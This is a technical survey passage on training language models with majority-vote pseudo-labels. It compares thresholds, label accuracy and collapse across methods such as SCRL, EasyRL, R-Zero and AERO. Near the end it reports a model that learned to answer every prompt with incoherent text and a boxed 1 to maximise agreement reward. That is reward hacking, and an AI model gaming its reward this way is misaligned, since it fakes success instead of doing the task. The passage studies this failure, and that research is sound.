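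I am cautious about the size of these effects. Nearly every change to the complete method, even a small one in either direction, lowers the score by eight points or more. The settings were compared on the same six benchmarks used for the main result, so some of the 51.0% may come from a lucky choice of settings. The penalty's effect is also hard to explain, because it lowers every sample's advantage by the same amount, which should have no effect on average for a small update. It could still matter when the algorithm makes several updates on the same samples.

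### Withholding the positive label

*What If Consensus Lies?* proposes SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), which gives the majority answer a positive label only if its share is at least 37.5% and its lead over the runner-up is more than 12.5 percentage points. The rule is aimed at close contests, but A passes both tests, with a share of 43.8% and a lead of 15.6 points. If one sample moved from A to B, the lead would be exactly 12.5 points and A would not get the label. By the sampling formula given earlier, about four in ten new sets of 64 samples would fail.

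SCRL also labels some answers as negative. These must have a share below 12.5%, and the model must have been at least as uncertain while writing them as it was on average for that question. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 0.208 in right responses and 0.288 in wrong ones on AIME 2024, and 0.245 and 0.272 on MATH-500. The reward for a sample with answer $a$ is

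$$R = p(a)\,\mathbb{1}[a = y^+] + \left(p(a) - 0.125\right)\mathbb{1}[a \in \mathcal{N}^-] - 0.1\left(\bar{H}(a) - \bar{H}\right)$$

where $p(a)$ is the answer's frequency, $y^+$ the positive label, $\mathcal{N}^-$ the set of negative labels, and $\bar{H}(a)$ and $\bar{H}$ the average entropies for that answer and for the question. GRPO then converts the rewards to advantages.

The table compares the advantages each method gives in the example. The SCRL values are for the case where C and all the single answers qualify as negative, and they leave out the small entropy term. The last column shows the result when one sample moves from A to B.

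| Answer | TTRL | DDRL | RESTRAIN (weights equal to frequencies) | SCRL | SCRL, split of 27 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.13 | +1 for 16 samples | +0.27 | +1.12 | +0.55 |
| B | −0.88 | not used | +0.01 | −0.70 | +0.55 |
| C | −0.88 | −1 for 4 samples | −0.29 | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| Each single answer | −0.88 | −1 | −0.49 | −1.15 | −2.03 |

In the original split, SCRL gives B a reward of zero, but zero is below the average for the question, so GRPO still pushes B down. When SCRL withholds the positive label, the average reward is negative, so GRPO pushes A and B up equally. Withholding the label therefore moves probability from the rare answers to the leading ones, and a single vote determines whether B gains or loses probability.

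With 64 samples per question, SCRL raised the average over five benchmarks from TTRL's 34.6% to 35.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 41.4% to 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 7B model's gain comes mostly from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which TTRL's training broke down. Without Minerva, the gain is 1.9 points. The 3B model scored 4.0 points lower on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL. The paper attributes this to the model's answers being scattered, partly because equivalent forms of the same number were counted separately, so the rule withheld the positive label too often.

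The ablation used Qwen2.5-3B.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Majority answer always gets the positive label | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| No negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Negative labels without the entropy test | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1% | 39.8% |

SCRL assumes that a weak majority is a worse guide than no positive label. The table offers little support for that on its own. Withholding positive labels raised the AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points, which is between one and two problems, and made no real difference on AMC. Without negative labels, which mark answers to avoid, the method did worse than TTRL on both tests, so they seem to matter at least as much as being strict about which answer to reward.

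AIME is a coarse measure for comparing thresholds. Across ten combinations of threshold settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored either between 18.5% and 19.2% or between 22.1% and 22.8% on AIME 2025. TTRL scored 19.0%. The two clusters are about one problem apart, so the apparent benefit of stricter thresholds could come from a single problem that the model learned in only some runs.

### Softer updates for smaller majorities

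PC-Dr.DPO, the method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keeps uncertain questions but is meant to make their updates gentler. It trains on pairs of responses with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each question, the program draws 32 samples and forms eight pairs, each with a winner that gives the chosen answer and a loser that gives another.

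Each pair has a score $\nu$ between 0 and 1, which is above one half if training has already made the winner more likely relative to the loser. The weight of pair $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 2 \times \text{majority share}$$

A smaller majority means a smaller $\beta$, which shifts weight toward pairs the model already ranks in the order the pseudo-label implies. These pairs contribute less to the update, so it shrinks. Its size has an upper limit proportional to $\sum_i w_i(1-\nu_i)$.

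The effect is slight in a simple case. Suppose a question has two pairs, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The first pair gets 61% of the weight with A's share of 43.8%, and would get 56% with a share of 90%. The limit on the update is only about 2% lower for the weaker majority. There is no effect on the first update after each new round of sampling. The method measures scores against the model that drew the samples, so every score is then one half and all the pairs get the same weight.

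From the second round on, the method also adds up, for each answer, how much the latest update raised the log-probability of the responses that gave it, and picks the answer with the highest total. B could therefore become the pseudo-label despite having fewer samples. Replacing this score with ordinary vote counts lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 44.6% on AMC and from 73.3% to 71.4% on MATH-500. Keeping the score but using a constant $\beta$ gave 42.0% on AMC and 72.3% on MATH-500. The 3.8-point drop on AMC with a constant $\beta$ is about three problems out of 83.

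PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but in two of those 24, training collapsed under every method. In the other 28 combinations, it beat all three competitors in 18 and tied the best of them in four. Its advantage over TTRL on MATH-500 ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points across five models.

This approach assumes that a small majority indicates an unstable vote, which is reasonable for a split of 28 to 18. The vote share can't reveal a majority that is stable but wrong. The constant-$\beta$ test isolates the effect of using the vote share, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from questions in the middle of the range.

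### Similar gains from opposite rules

A method that contradicts DDRL provides a useful check. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that minority answers contain information that TTRL throws away. Their method, DARE, rewards each answer roughly in proportion to its frequency, with more weight for answers the model wrote with low token entropy. It adds a bonus:

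$$b(a) = \left(1 - p(a)\right)\left(1 - u(a)\right)$$

where $p(a)$ is the answer's frequency and $u(a)$ its average token entropy. If the entropies are equal, B gets a larger bonus than A. DARE then removes the rarest answers from training. In the example, DDRL drops B and trains against the single answers, while DARE rewards B and, with a high enough cutoff, drops the single answers.

Both approaches improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by similar amounts on AIME 2024.

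| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, as reported by Yu and colleagues | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| TTRL, as reported by Du and colleagues | 15.8% | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| TTRL without normalization | 20.6% | not reported | 75.0% |
| DDRL before fine-tuning | 20.2% | 46.3% | 74.6% |
| DARE | 19.8% | 50.2% | 73.6% |

If samples in the middle band were the main source of harm, rewarding the runner-up should have done worse than leaving it out. On AMC it did better, although the papers' setups may differ. Results for Llama-3.1-8B don't settle the matter either, because the ranking of the methods depends on the test. On AIME 2024, the papers report 21.9% for SCRL, 16.7% for RESTRAIN and 13.3% for DDRL, against 10.0% for TTRL. On AMC, they report 40.0% for RESTRAIN, 38.6% for DDRL and 36.1% for SCRL, against 32.3% for TTRL.

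A direct test would train the same model several times with fixed advantages and no fine-tuning stage. Some runs would drop the samples whose answers fall in the middle band, and the others would drop the same number at random, with the same balance of positives and negatives. None of these papers reports this comparison.

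## Choosing which questions to train on

A training program can also drop whole questions based on vote share, but both high and low shares have a drawback. When nearly all samples agree, the pseudo-label is most reliable, but nearly all samples get the same reward, so the model has little to learn from. When the samples split, the rewards differ more, but the label is more often wrong.

### How much a question can teach

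The rewards for a question have a variance of $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of samples that match the label. The variance is 0.25 when half the samples match, 0.0475 when 95% do, and zero when all do.

The same expression sets the size of the training update. Let $\mu^+$ be the average change to the model from a rewarded sample with an advantage of 1, and $\mu^-$ the same for an unrewarded sample. Giving every sample the same advantage has no effect on average, so $f\mu^+ + (1-f)\mu^- = 0$. With advantages $A^+$ and $A^-$, the average update is then

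$$f A^+\mu^+ + (1-f)A^-\mu^- = f(1-f)\,(A^+ - A^-)\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

With fixed advantages of +1 and −1, the update is proportional to $f(1-f)$. GRPO's normalization makes the difference $A^+ - A^-$ equal to $1/\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the update shrinks more slowly, as $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. By this measure, a question with 95% agreement has 19% of the effect of an evenly split one under fixed advantages, and 44% under GRPO. Small groups reduce the effect further because their samples are more likely to all agree. With eight samples per question, an answer with a true share of 95% appears in every sample 66% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question.

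To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled questions. For 300 of them, the majority share is 96%, and 94% of the majority answers are right. For another 300, the share is 75%, and 75% of the majority answers are right. For the last 400, the share is 45%, and 40% of the majority answers are right.

| Lowest share accepted (illustrative) | Questions kept | Wrong labels | Label accuracy | Average $f(1-f)$ |
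|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 18 | 94% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 600 | 93 | 85% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 333 | 67% | 0.17 |

Suppose a wrong label does as much harm as a right label with the same share does good. Adding up $f(1-f)$ over the right labels and subtracting it for the wrong ones gives 10 for the strictest threshold, 38 for the middle one and 18 for the loosest. Also dropping the near-unanimous questions would leave 28, from half as many questions. So the lower limit of a band keeps out wrong labels, while the upper limit mostly reduces computing time.

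If a question has only two possible answers and the majority answer's share of the samples, $f$, equals its probability of being correct, the net benefit per question is proportional to $f(1-f)(2f-1)$. This peaks at a share of about 79%, or about 85% with GRPO's normalization. These values depend heavily on calibration. If a model's modest majorities are nearly always right, as base models' were on GSM8K, the best share is close to one half.

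### Keeping questions with high agreement

Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that voting could produce training data. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this with Google's PaLM-540B. The model answered each training question 32 times at temperature 0.7, and they fine-tuned it on every response that reached the majority answer. Voting accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, and from 63.4% to 67.9% on ANLI-A3, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

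Huang, Gu and colleagues set no minimum share for the questions they were given, and required high agreement only for extra questions that the model wrote itself. But keeping every response that matched the majority answer still gave more weight to questions with high agreement, because a question with 30 matching responses supplied three times as many examples as one with ten. On GSM8K, wrong majority answers tended to have smaller shares, so they added relatively few examples. Unanimous questions were also more useful here than in reinforcement learning, because the responses were sampled using prompts with worked examples, and part of the training taught the model to give the same responses without them.

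Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a 2025 method from Shafayat and colleagues, rewards majority answers much as TTRL does and can restrict training to questions with consistent answers. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter delayed the collapse that otherwise occurs in long SRT runs.

A strict threshold can also discard too much. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different kind of vote in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Their model writes several solutions to a question, then judges each one repeatedly as correct or incorrect. With a threshold of 0.8, a solution becomes a positive example if at least 80% of its verdicts are "correct" and a negative example if at least 80% are "incorrect". All other solutions are discarded. They then train the model with DPO on pairs of positive and negative solutions.

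The table shows accuracy on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests had two to eight.

| Model | Before | Threshold 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 38.4% | 40.7% | 39.6% | 39.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 48.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 47.5% | 53.6% |

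The 4B model's verdicts became more accurate as the threshold rose, but its results were nearly the same at 0.6 and 0.8. The 12B model gained nothing at 0.8. Qi and colleagues report that a threshold this high can leave too little data. The 1B model's verdicts were poor, and training made it worse at every threshold except the strictest. No single threshold suited all three models, even though they belong to one family and trained on the same puzzles.

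The 4B model did somewhat better when it trained on the easy puzzles first and then on harder ones with four or five people (44.8%) than when it trained on a mix of both from the start (41.1%). When the second stage used true labels, the model reached 53.3%.

### EasyRL and the questions left over

EasyRL, the method in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), follows this order. It first trains the model by ordinary reinforcement learning on 2,000 easy math problems with known answers. The model then answers 18,000 harder problems without known answers, twice each. If the two answers match, the shared answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they differ, the model may be shown both and either choose one or solve the problem again. After training on these labels, the new model repeats the process on the remaining problems.

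Yu, Zhang and colleagues describe a cutoff of 0.3 on the entropy of the answers, but their counts fit a looser rule from an appendix, which takes 30% of the questions on which the model's two answers differed. The cutoff would exclude all of those questions, because two different answers always have an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). In the first round, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave matching answers to 16.5% of the 18,000 questions, or about 2,975. Adding 30% of the other 15,025 gives the 7,483 labels that the paper reports. About 60% of the first labels therefore came from questions on which the model's answers differed.

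This also explains why requiring three matching answers instead of two lowered label accuracy from 31.9% to 30.4%, and requiring four lowered it to 28.2%. A stricter test should make agreement more reliable, but fewer questions passed it, and the 30% rule filled most of the training set with questions that had failed. Matching answers made up 40% of the labels with two answers per question and only 20% with four.

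The reported rise in label accuracy holds for the full pool of questions but not for the questions the method adds in later rounds. When each new version of the 1.5B model labeled the full pool again, accuracy rose from 32% to 37% and then 38%. The method adds only questions left over from earlier rounds, and accuracy on those was 25% in the second round and 14% in the third. For the 7B model, accuracy rose from 41% to 46% on the full pool but fell to 14% on the last questions added.

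Average test accuracy still improved, from 37.1% after the first round to 40.3% after the third for the smaller model. Two further rounds brought no clear gain. Labels that were 14% accurate did less harm than one might expect, because of the lucky hits described in the previous section and because the 2,000 true labels stayed in the training set.

EasyRL came close to matching GRPO trained with true labels for all 20,000 problems. Yu, Zhang and colleagues emphasize that EasyRL scored higher, by 40.3% to 39.5% for the smaller model and 50.6% to 49.5% for the larger one, but both leads come from AIME 2024, where the differences were three problems and two problems out of 30. On the average of the other four benchmarks, full labels were slightly ahead. EasyRL was still a large improvement on training with the 2,000 easy labels alone, which gave 35.7% and 43.3%.

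### Keeping questions in the middle

Other systems favor questions on which a model's answers disagree. *R-Zero* (2025) describes a method that starts with no questions. One model, the challenger, writes them for another, the solver, and the two take turns training. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the solver's answers match its most common one. The solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, using its own most common answers as labels.

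Wei and colleagues, who reuse the challenger's reward, write it as

$$r = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - 2\left|p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - r_{\text{rep}}\right\}$$

where $p_1$ is the majority answer's share and $r_{\text{rep}}$ is the proportion of the batch that closely resembles the question. Without the repetition penalty, a share of 50% earns 1, shares of 25% and 75% earn 0.5, and unanimity earns nothing. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies, even a perfect split among them earns only 0.75.

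If the correct answers were known, choosing questions that the solver gets right half the time would maximize the variance of its rewards. Vote share is a poor substitute for success rate, because the most common answer can have 50% of the votes and still be wrong, in which case the solver succeeds less than half the time, and possibly never. A badly worded question can also split the votes, so a reward based on vote share can't distinguish a question with two defensible readings from one at the edge of the solver's ability.

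*R-Zero* reports that three iterations raised the average math score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the training labels, judged against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third.

### An entropy band and a second opinion

*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as question writer, solver and critic. In each round, the model writes 1,000 questions and answers each one 16 times. AERO divides the entropy of each question's answers by its largest possible value, 4 bits for 16 samples, and keeps questions that score between 0.3 and 0.7. It treats questions that score lower as mastered and those that score higher as chaos.

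An entropy band selects different questions from a band on the majority share. If the samples split 8 to 8 between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit and the score is 0.25, so AERO classes the question as mastered. No question with only two distinct answers can score high enough to enter the band. When every wrong answer is different, the band admits questions where 7 to 12 of the 16 samples give the most common answer. This may improve the labels by accident, because it favors questions where no other answer is nearly as common.

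AERO replaces the vote for the label with what it calls independent counterfactual correction. For each of the two most common answers, it gives the model a solution and prompts it to assume that the solution is wrong and solve the problem again. If both new attempts reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise the solver does not train on the question.

Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on problems written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the reference. Between the first and fifth rounds, the accuracy of majority labels fell from 70% to 35.06%, and that of corrected labels fell from 72.27% to 50.91%. The corrected labels may be more accurate partly because the correction gives no label when the two attempts disagree. DeepSeek-R1 will also have made some errors, particularly on the later, harder problems.

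The ablation offers some of the clearest support for training only on questions in a middle band of entropy. The untrained model averaged 45.7% on nine benchmarks, and the full method averaged 48.5%. Training on all the generated questions, whatever their entropy, removed nearly the whole gain, giving 45.8%. Keeping the band but using majority labels gave 46.9%. Choosing the questions therefore mattered more than improving their labels. However, these are the best scores from five rounds, and the majority-label version may have peaked while its labels were still fairly accurate.

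### A clear lead over the runner-up

DiagEvo, the method of Wei and colleagues, adds a requirement to the band. It keeps a question if

$$0.25 \le p_1 \le 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad p_1 \ge 1.6\,p_2$$

where $p_2$ is the share of the second most common answer. The running example of 28 samples against 18 passes the first test and narrowly fails the second, with a ratio of 1.56. SCRL's rule in the previous section, which uses the difference between the shares, accepted it.

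DiagEvo applies this rule using only 12 samples. A 5-to-3 split passes and a 6-to-4 split fails, although the lead is two votes in both. Each lead is less than one standard deviation by the earlier formula for the variance of a lead, so a new set of samples could easily reverse either decision.

The requirement still seems to help. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five math benchmarks by 1.4 points, to 72.3%. Scores on the individual benchmarks varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points between runs of the full method, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Lowering the required ratio to 1.2 reduced the average to 71.6%, and raising it to 2.0 reduced it to 71.3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule removes too many questions.

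DiagEvo also changes how the challenger chooses its topics. An outside model compares failed and successful solutions, identifies the cause of the failure (such as not checking that a solution is allowed) and stores it in a memory. The challenger then writes new questions that target the most frequent causes. To measure the effect on labels, Wei and colleagues gave 200 generated questions per round to solvers trained in three ways, and people checked the reference answers. With the band alone, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Fifth-round accuracy was 72% with the memory and 75% with both the memory and the ratio rule.

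The last step, from 72% to 75%, is a difference of six questions. The test counts all 200 questions, including those the rule would reject, so it doesn't measure the effect of filtering. The gain suggests that better-chosen training questions produced a slightly better solver. The labels that pass the filter could be considerably more accurate than 75%.

### Why label accuracy rises or falls

These results look contradictory until one separates changes in the model from changes in the questions.

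| Labels and questions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyRL (1.5B), full pool each time | 32% | 37% | 38% | | |
| EasyRL (1.5B), newly added questions | 32% | 25% | 14% | | |
| R-Zero, generated questions | 79% | | 63% | | |
| AERO, majority labels | 70% | 62% | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| AERO, corrected labels | 72% | 75% | 65% | 61% | 51% |
| DiagEvo's comparison run, band only | 83% | | | | 65% |

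The levels aren't comparable across systems, since the questions and the reference answers differ. The directions are more informative. Let $a_t(Q)$ be the label accuracy of the model from round $t$ on a set of questions $Q$. The change from the first round to the third is

$$a_3(Q_3) - a_1(Q_1) = \left[a_3(Q_1) - a_1(Q_1)\right] + \left[a_3(Q_3) - a_3(Q_1)\right]$$

The first bracket measures the model's improvement on a fixed set of questions, and the second measures how much harder the new questions are for the same model. For EasyRL's smaller model, taking the full pool as $Q_1$, the first is +6 points and the second is −25, for a total of about −18. A line in the table can therefore fall even while the solver is improving.

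In EasyRL, the second term is large because each round leaves behind the questions on which the model's answers disagreed most. The average official difficulty rating of these questions rose only from 6.7 in the first round to 7.0 in the third, on a ten-point scale, while label accuracy fell by more than half. Disagreement among the model's answers identified questions that were hard for it in ways the ratings didn't capture.

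Systems that write their own questions are designed to make them harder over time. As the solver improves, its answers to old questions become unanimous and those questions are no longer rewarded, so the challenger has to find harder ones. The band keeps the vote share roughly constant, but the same share is weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. With a fixed band, label accuracy should therefore fall as the questions get harder, as it did in all three systems.

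One could separate the two terms for generated questions by keeping the first round's questions and having every later solver label them again. If accuracy on that fixed set also fell, harder questions could not explain the drop, because the solver would be getting worse at the same questions.

### What a small labeled sample can establish

The thresholds in these methods range from 25% agreement to complete agreement, and none has a justification that would apply to another model or set of questions. Researchers can set a better threshold using a few hundred questions with known answers.

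Labeled questions can show how accurate the pseudo-labels are at each level of agreement. If the majority answer is right for 90 of 100 labeled questions above an agreement threshold, the 95% interval for label accuracy is about 83% to 94%. If it is right for 360 of 400, the interval is about 87% to 93%. Only questions above the threshold count toward these totals, so if the threshold keeps 30% of the pool, getting 100 of them takes about 330 randomly chosen questions.

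The decision to lower the threshold should depend more on the accuracy just below it than on the average accuracy above it. In the first table of this section, lowering the threshold from 90% to 60% reduces average accuracy only from 94% to 85%, but the labels it adds are right just 75% of the time. Lowering it again adds labels that are right 40% of the time. A labeler should therefore sample questions separately from each range of vote shares to estimate its accuracy. With 100 questions per range and results at exactly these rates, the confidence intervals would be about 66% to 82% for the middle group and 31% to 50% for the bottom one. If a label has to be right more than half the time to be worth using, that is enough to keep the middle group and drop the bottom one. It isn't enough to choose between thresholds of 60% and 65%, and anyone who compares many thresholds on the same sample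 should check the best one on fresh questions.

The labeled sample has to resemble the questions that the threshold will filter. EasyRL's 2,000 labeled problems have difficulty ratings of 3.0 to 4.5, while its unlabeled ones run from 5.0 to 10.0. A threshold set on the labeled problems would probably be too lenient for the unlabeled ones. The measurement also goes out of date, because training changes the model's vote shares and, in systems like R-Zero, the questions change as well. Someone would have to label a new sample every few rounds, and finding the correct answers to newly generated problems takes work.

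The best threshold for training depends on the amount of data and the contrast as well as label accuracy. Wei and colleagues chose the ratio of 1.6 by training models with different settings and comparing them on 600 labeled questions, half from MATH and half from the general-knowledge test MMLU. This takes a training run for every candidate. A plan with fewer runs would first use the labeled sample to rule out thresholds whose added labels are mostly wrong, then train models only for the few that remain.

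## What training on majority votes does to the signal

Training a model on majority votes rewards the majority answer, which makes that answer more frequent whether or not it is right. After enough training, nearly every question has a large majority, and the size of the majority no longer helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How the majority's share grows

He and colleagues calculated this effect for an idealized update, which maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Every sample with the majority answer earns 1 and every other sample earns 0, so changing the relative probabilities within either group would add to the penalty and gain nothing. Only the majority answer's total share matters. If that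 share is $p$ before the update and $q$ after it, the best $q$ maximizes

$$q - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. In the running example, answer A has 28 of 64 samples, or odds of 28 to 36. Three updates with $\beta = 1$ raise its share from 0.44 to 0.68, then 0.85, then 0.94.

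The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If A had a 55% chance of being right at the start, it still has a 55% chance after training raises its share of the samples to 94%. In the previous section's invented set of 1,000 questions, label accuracy ranged from 94% for the largest majorities to 40% for the smallest. If training drives every share to nearly 100% without changing any majority answer, the labels are as accurate as before, but their frequencies no longer show which ones are more likely to be correct.

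He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes during training and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result for the model's most likely response.

Whether the majority answer stays the same depends on the number of samples per vote. It never changed in He and colleagues' check, which used 1,024 samples, but their main experiments used eight. With eight samples, B would get more votes than A about 23% of the time in the running example. If B wins a few early votes, training could make it the dominant answer.

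Real updates are also much smaller than the ideal one with $\beta = 1$. In the same check, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time. The majority answer's share rose from 7% to 15% at the first step to 18% to 40% at the tenth, 80% to 91% at the twentieth and 98.5% to 99.8% at the fiftieth. Its odds grew by a factor of only 1.14 to 1.18 per step on average, but 50 steps removed almost all disagreement.

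A KL penalty measured from the original model would stop A's share at 0.68 with $\beta = 1$. In the theorem, however, each penalty is relative to the latest model, so the limit moves with every update. Training runs also use a far smaller $\beta$, or no penalty. He and colleagues tested $\beta = 0.005$, which would let the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ before the penalty stopped them. In their test, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

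### Rise and collapse in long runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 competition problems in DAPO-17k to compare majority-vote rewards with true labels. At first, the model trained on votes matched or beat the one trained on true labels on three other sets of competition problems. Then its average vote reward kept rising while its accuracy on those three sets fell.

The proportion of correct rewards fell too. The lucky hits described earlier can keep that proportion high while the samples are spread over many answers, but they disappear as more of the samples agree on the same wrong answer.

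He and colleagues varied the temperature, the KL penalty, the number of samples and the number of updates per batch, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Drawing more samples makes each vote more reliable, but it also made collapse come sooner. Runs with 32 samples per question collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight lasted the full pass through the data. Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse until around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

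In a separate test, He et al. trained the same model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which favors confident responses and involves no vote. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

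Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They used their own method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), with 32 samples per question for each vote, and tested the models on competition problems outside the training sets.

| Model | Training questions | Result with vote rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
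| | MATH (12,000 problems) | Matched true labels, but collapsed after more than two passes |
| | AIME, 1983–2023 | Matched or beat true labels over ten passes |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | Collapsed |
| | MATH | Stable |
| | AIME, 1983–2023 | Mixed |

When trained on majority votes on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at about 75% of the final score it reached with true labels. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with incoherent text and a boxed 1. Giving the same answer to every question earns the highest possible vote reward, because all the samples for each question then agree.

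The convergence theorem doesn't predict this outcome. It treats each question separately, so each should keep its first majority answer and majority accuracy should stay where it began. For most questions that answer was not 1, so the assumption of a stable majority must have failed. The timing also suggests a different mechanism. Each step used 16 questions, so the model had seen at most 9,600 of DAPO's 17,398 problems when it peaked, and repeated rewards for the same question can't have caused the decline. The model must have learned something that carried over between questions, such as how to produce agreement without solving the problem.

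How soon a model fails varies widely. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO-17k, the proportion of correct rewards was near zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed above 80% throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports long training runs that used either votes or the model's own certainty as the reward. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B avoided failure, and only with votes.

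### Small training sets and useful wrong labels

Whether vote training ends in collapse can depend on the number of training questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO-17k ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Runs with 128 questions or fewer stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. In three repetitions, the 32-question run never collapsed and the 512-question run always did. He et al. suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original model, about half that of the model trained on 512.

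Dataset size can't be the only factor, since TTRL raised accuracy on MATH-500, which has 500 questions. Difficulty probably matters too. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes when they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by true pass rate or by vote share. Average vote reward quickly settled near 0.9. This left the model little to learn from, which may explain why it stayed stable.

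He and colleagues then chose 32 questions whose majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. One or two labels were right in some early steps, but none were after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. On the training questions, the majority answers' vote shares approached 100% even though every label was wrong. Training on majority votes can therefore make frequency useless for predicting correctness on the training questions without harming the model's general ability.

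They also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the response with the highest confidence reward was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved in the earlier test of 25 problems when the model trained on them directly, so almost any training that makes the model more decisive may fix them.

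Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a broader explanation, which is that one update combines many questions, so the errors from wrong labels can cancel out. They measured the direction in which each response would change the model. For batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own samples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimate that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

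This works only if the errors differ between questions. Wilson and colleagues flipped rewards based on true labels, either at random or by a shared rule that favored short wrong responses over long right ones. They then estimated the cosine between the average updates from the flipped and original rewards, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By response length |
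|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from estimation error. The majority vote, which got 7.5% of rewards wrong on the same responses, also scored 1.00. This suggests how the same process can produce both early success and later collapse. Mistakes about the details of separate problems mostly cancel out, but a habit that earns reward on every problem, such as always answering 1, does not.

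Training on other problems corrected some wrong majority answers. Wilson and colleagues tested the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which they didn't use for training. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps of vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. About 4% of the initially right majority answers became wrong.

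Training on true labels still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Single-sample accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points with vote rewards and 26 with true labels. Vote training thus made the model's answers far more consistent but corrected few majority answers. On the training questions, the average vote reward exceeded accuracy by 9 points at the start and by 15 later. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points.

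These training runs used one model and 20 steps, so they can't rule out a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues report that the randomness of the model's output rose sharply after step 15. The errors also added up slightly faster than independent errors would over the nine steps they checked for this.

### Why better scores don't vindicate the labels

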